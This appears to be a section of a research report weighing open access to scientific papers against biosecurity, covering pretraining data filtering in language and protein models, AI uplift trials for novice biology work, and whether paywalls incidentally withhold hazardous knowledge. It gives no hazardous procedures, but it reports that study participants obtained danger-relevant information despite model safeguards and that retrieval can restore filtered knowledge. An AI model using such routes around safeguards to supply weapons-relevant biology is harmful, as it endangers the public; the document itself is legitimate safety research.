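A ten-month project then takes eleven months. A team that runs one project after another finishes about 9% fewer in the same period, since 1/1.10 is about 0.91.

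AI changes this calculation because it speeds up some steps more than others. The table compares three hypothetical versions of the same project, with times in months.

| Case | Reading if all papers are open | Reading if some are closed | Other work | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10% |
| AI halves the other work | 2 | 3 | 4 | 17% |
| AI reads four times as fast, but only the open half of the papers | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 | 9% |

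In the second case, the delay is still one month, but it makes up a larger part of a shorter project. If AI makes experiments and analysis faster, closed papers could matter more than they do now. In the third case, the researchers finish sooner than they would without AI, but they save only half as much time as they could have if the papers were open.

Some projects consist almost entirely of reading. A systematic review typically takes 6 to 18 months, according to Lau and Golder, and a 50% increase in reading time would add nearly six months to a one-year review. The formula also leaves out projects that closed access makes impossible. A chemist who wants to train a model on measurements from closed papers may be unable to build one without them.

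In most laboratory science, other bottlenecks probably matter more than closed papers and data. Chemists must confirm predictions by experiment. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that many chemical datasets are small because each measurement is expensive. In ChemPile, a large open collection of chemical data, the biggest dataset contains about 5.8 billion tokens and the smallest 1,935. Biologists face similar limits in experiments on cells and animals, and a new drug needs years of clinical trials.

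Chemists also know a good deal that they do not write down, such as how to rescue a failing reaction. Results can depend on uncontrolled conditions, including seasonal changes in the laboratory, which chemists may mention to colleagues but leave out of the paper. Opening every journal would not give an AI model that information.

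## Whether removing data makes scientific AI safer, and what it costs

A paywall keeps a paper out of a training corpus whatever the paper contains. A developer worried about misuse can instead remove only hazardous material, which is called pretraining data filtering. Experiments since 2025 have measured the hazardous knowledge a model loses this way more thoroughly than the useful knowledge it loses.

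### Filtering what language models read

The most detailed experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages, with a larger share of academic papers in the final stage. The models differed mainly in how much text about hazardous biology the researchers had removed.

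To find that text, they started with 15,231 papers that specialists had identified as close to biological threats. Another AI model extracted a list of 6,178 technical terms from these papers. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that stage to 5.0%.

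O'Brien and colleagues could not responsibly test the models on how to make a weapon, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless themselves but close to dangerous ones. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The score for guessing in that version is also 25%.

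| Test | No filter | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed. The higher average for the milder filter comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

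These results are weak evidence of how much the filtering would hinder virologists. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions to check for damage to ordinary biology knowledge, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The list of terms also included "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly", which are common in harmless research. Many of the pages removed by the keywords alone were probably harmless, because when the researchers ran the classifier on the flagged pages at a more neutral setting, it removed only 0.94% of all the web pages, about a ninth as many as the keywords had.

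Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They replaced the lost text with other documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount. The score on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that disappeared was:

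(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%

Scores for general knowledge, computer code and prose did not fall significantly. When Chen and colleagues made the filter stricter, scores fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the subjects where scientists would most want help.

A filter that does well in testing may still fail on real training data. The researchers found that a large model following written instructions classified trial documents best. But when they added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard-related questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. An AI model had written the trial documents, and real training text may have been too different from them.

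Better filtering methods may preserve more of a model's useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that removing individual tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to the abilities meant to be kept. With token-level filtering, a review article that mentions a dangerous experiment in one paragraph could stay in the corpus without that paragraph.

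All these models were much smaller and weaker than the best models of late 2026, and outsiders know little about what the leading developers filter. OpenAI said it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing details of their training data partly because of copyright risk. The lawsuits over training may therefore make it harder for outsiders to check whether a safety filter works.

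### When the model can look the papers up

A model that uses retrieval can draw on a paper even if the paper was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They had an AI model write a hard question about each abstract, then gave the filtered models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

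O'Brien and colleagues point out that an AI model may add little to such a search, because anyone who can run it through a model could also run it without one. But a novice may not understand the results, and a model that can read a paper can also explain it. Filtering should matter most where the hazardous papers are hard to find or the model has no web access.

A company that runs a model on its own servers could use this weakness by leaving hazardous papers out of training and keeping them in a separate collection that the model searches only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A vaccine laboratory would then get most of the help that a filtered model could not give from memory. The developer of an open-weight model does not have this option, because it cannot control what users connect to the model after they download it.

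### Removing viral proteins from protein models

Specialised models learn from sequences rather than prose, so a developer can filter by organism without a list of suspicious words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues) tested this approach in October 2026. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used ESM-2, a common design for protein models. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the units of a protein, from the rest of the sequence.

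The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed increasingly large sets of proteins from the training data. The smallest set contained proteins from viruses that infect humans. The next two covered viruses that infect any eukaryote, then all viruses. The largest also included non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers tested only the two broadest filters.

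Their main practical test used results from deep mutational scanning, which measures many variants of a protein in the laboratory. The model ranked the same variants from best to worst, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and the laboratory ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The test used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

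At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed it for other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the fall was 0.068. Smaller models showed no significant fall, mainly because they were poor at the task even with all the data. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by only 0.071 for the filtered one. Both improved by about 0.23 on other proteins. The filter thus mostly prevented larger models from improving on viral proteins, which suggests that it would matter more at even larger sizes. But the team trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are uncertain.

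Just over half of the total fall came from six sets of measurements on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation for these six fell by an average of 0.342, and retroviruses are the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that the filter had an effect. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models had been best at predicting retroviruses, so their correlation had the furthest to fall there. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses in general, and removing the same data from a better model could affect more families.

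A narrow filter achieved much of what a wide one did. For the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries and raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 on a standard measure. The narrowest, which removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, took out 0.11% of the entries and raised the error by 0.102. It therefore had nearly two thirds of the effect while removing about a fortieth as much data. The increase in error was also largely confined to the viral families that the researchers had removed. Both findings support proposals to restrict small, well-defined sets of data, such as the tiered access plan for pathogen data.

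Filtering was not a durable safeguard for open-weight models, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data would be difficult for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The tests measured skill at predicting viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark for protein models yet connects the two.

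### What vaccine and antiviral research loses

Vaccine and antiviral researchers also use the predictions that a filter takes away. Vaccine designers look for parts of a viral protein that cannot change much without disabling the virus, since a vaccine aimed at those parts should work for longer. HIV researchers look for such parts too, and Maiwald and colleagues found the largest loss in the viral family that includes HIV.

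A laboratory with a filtered model can still make the measurements itself or use a model trained only on viruses. Both options take time, but none of the filtering experiments measured how much. A 0.124 drop in correlation might add a few rounds of testing to one project and make the model useless for another.

The developers of two well-known open-weight biological models accepted this tradeoff. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Evo 2's developers did not train an otherwise identical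 model on the missing genomes, so nobody knows how much of this weakness came from the exclusion.

Evo 2's training data excluded many more viruses than the dangerous ones. The exclusion covered viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, so the model is also less useful to a scientist studying a tomato virus. Viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the data, so the exclusion doesn't hinder researchers who hope to use them against bacterial infections. The ESM-2 results suggest that a narrower exclusion could have provided much of the protection, though the two models differ too much to be sure.

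Most users of biological AI probably lose little when pathogen data is withheld. Models for protein engineering and small-molecule design together make up around half of those in a database that Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes. Models that predict the properties of pathogens are a smaller category, but important for biosecurity. The loss therefore falls on a small group of scientists whose work matters most during an epidemic. Lifting data limits during an outbreak, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would not immediately improve a model trained without the data, because someone would first have to retrain it.

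### How much AI adds to biological capability

Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on how much an unfiltered model would help someone do harm. The best studies published in 2026 found different results for computer work and laboratory work.

AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

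That comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small, and only ten of its 57 participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Still, the AI models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so people who learned to use them better could gain more. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

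The largest laboratory trial found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

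So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real difference, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

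A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes part of the weak result to the AI models. It reports an analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined one task that began with planning on a computer. Hong's team had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for its hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

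Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as protection. The scientists draw on their own long laboratory experience, but the paper does not test what novices can do with current models.

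The danger from experts is harder to study, because a trial would need skilled scientists to attempt something dangerous. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases of concerning biology in which the users were scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Companies also test their own models, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds the results hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

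None of these studies compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so they do not show how much of the help came from hazardous papers. The laboratory trial suggests that some of it came from other sources. Participants with AI had their clearest advantage in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Textbooks and videos teach this routine skill, and a developer could not remove it from a corpus without making the model much less useful to biologists.

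### Whether paywalls protect by accident

If filtering training data can make a model safer, paywalls might too, since they keep some hazardous papers out of training corpora along with harmless ones. Advocates of open access would then have to weigh the loss of this protection against the benefits of their proposals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has published one million papers and 1% of them are hazardous. Half of the hazardous papers and half of the harmless ones are behind paywalls. The paywalls would then keep out 5,000 hazardous papers and 495,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones would keep out 9,000 hazardous papers and 19,800 harmless ones.

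| What the developer trains on | Hazardous papers left | Harmless papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Free papers only | 5,000 | 495,000 |
| All papers, after filtering | 1,000 | 970,200 |
| Free papers only, after filtering | 500 | 485,100 |

Paywalls remove 99 harmless papers for every hazardous one, while the filter removes about two. Once a developer uses the filter, paywalls keep out only another 500 hazardous papers, along with 485,100 harmless ones.

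The filter's advantage over a paywall is even greater if we count hazardous facts instead of papers. Several papers often report the same fact, so a paywall that leaves half of the hazardous papers in the corpus may leave nearly all of the hazardous facts. A filter has the same problem with the papers it misses, but it misses far fewer.

### How the assumptions hold up

The example assumes that hazardous papers are paywalled as often as others. There seems to be no published count of how much pathogen research is free to read. About half of biomedical papers are, but the share is over 80% in tropical medicine, which studies many dangerous infections. Scientists also have a strong reason to share work on pathogens during an outbreak, and CORD-19 is a large open collection of coronavirus papers for machine analysis.

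If 80% of the hazardous papers were free, paywalls would keep out only 2,000 of them, along with 498,000 harmless papers. Even if all 10,000 hazardous papers were behind paywalls, the paywalls would also keep out 490,000 harmless papers, or 49 for each hazardous one.

The example also assumes that a paywall hides a paper's hazardous content. But O'Brien and colleagues wrote their 1,000 hazard-related questions from abstracts alone, which paywalls rarely cover. Abstracts rarely include a full method, so a paywall may still hide practical details. It hides less from the leading developers, who have often had access to closed works.

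Copyright offers almost no accidental protection for protein models because their training sequences are mostly public. Protection depends on developers deliberately excluding data, as they did for Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

The assumption about the filter is the most doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on documents whose correct labels they knew, mostly biology papers or rewritten versions of them. The list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but the published figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Applied to a million biology papers like these, the list would remove 9,800 hazardous papers and about 530,000 harmless ones, more than the paywalls do. The list looked far more precise on the web, where it removed 8.4% of pages, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology.

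How much a keyword filter removes also depends heavily on the choice of words. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three lists to CORD-19, an open collection of literature that scientists had assembled to fight the COVID-19 pandemic. A short list of precise terms removed 0.46% of the records, a longer one chosen by people removed 20.87%, and the full list removed 70.40%. Meng and Zhang did not train models on what remained, so it is unclear how much safer the longer lists would have made a model.

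Even an accurate filter's mistakes are concentrated in certain fields. The 19,800 harmless papers removed in the example are only 2% of the harmless total, but nearly all of them would probably be about viruses, immunity or laboratory methods. If the million papers included 60,000 harmless ones on virology and all the mistakes fell there, the filter would remove a third of that literature. Unlike paywalls, which affect every field, a filter mostly removes papers by scientists who study the same hazards in order to prevent them.
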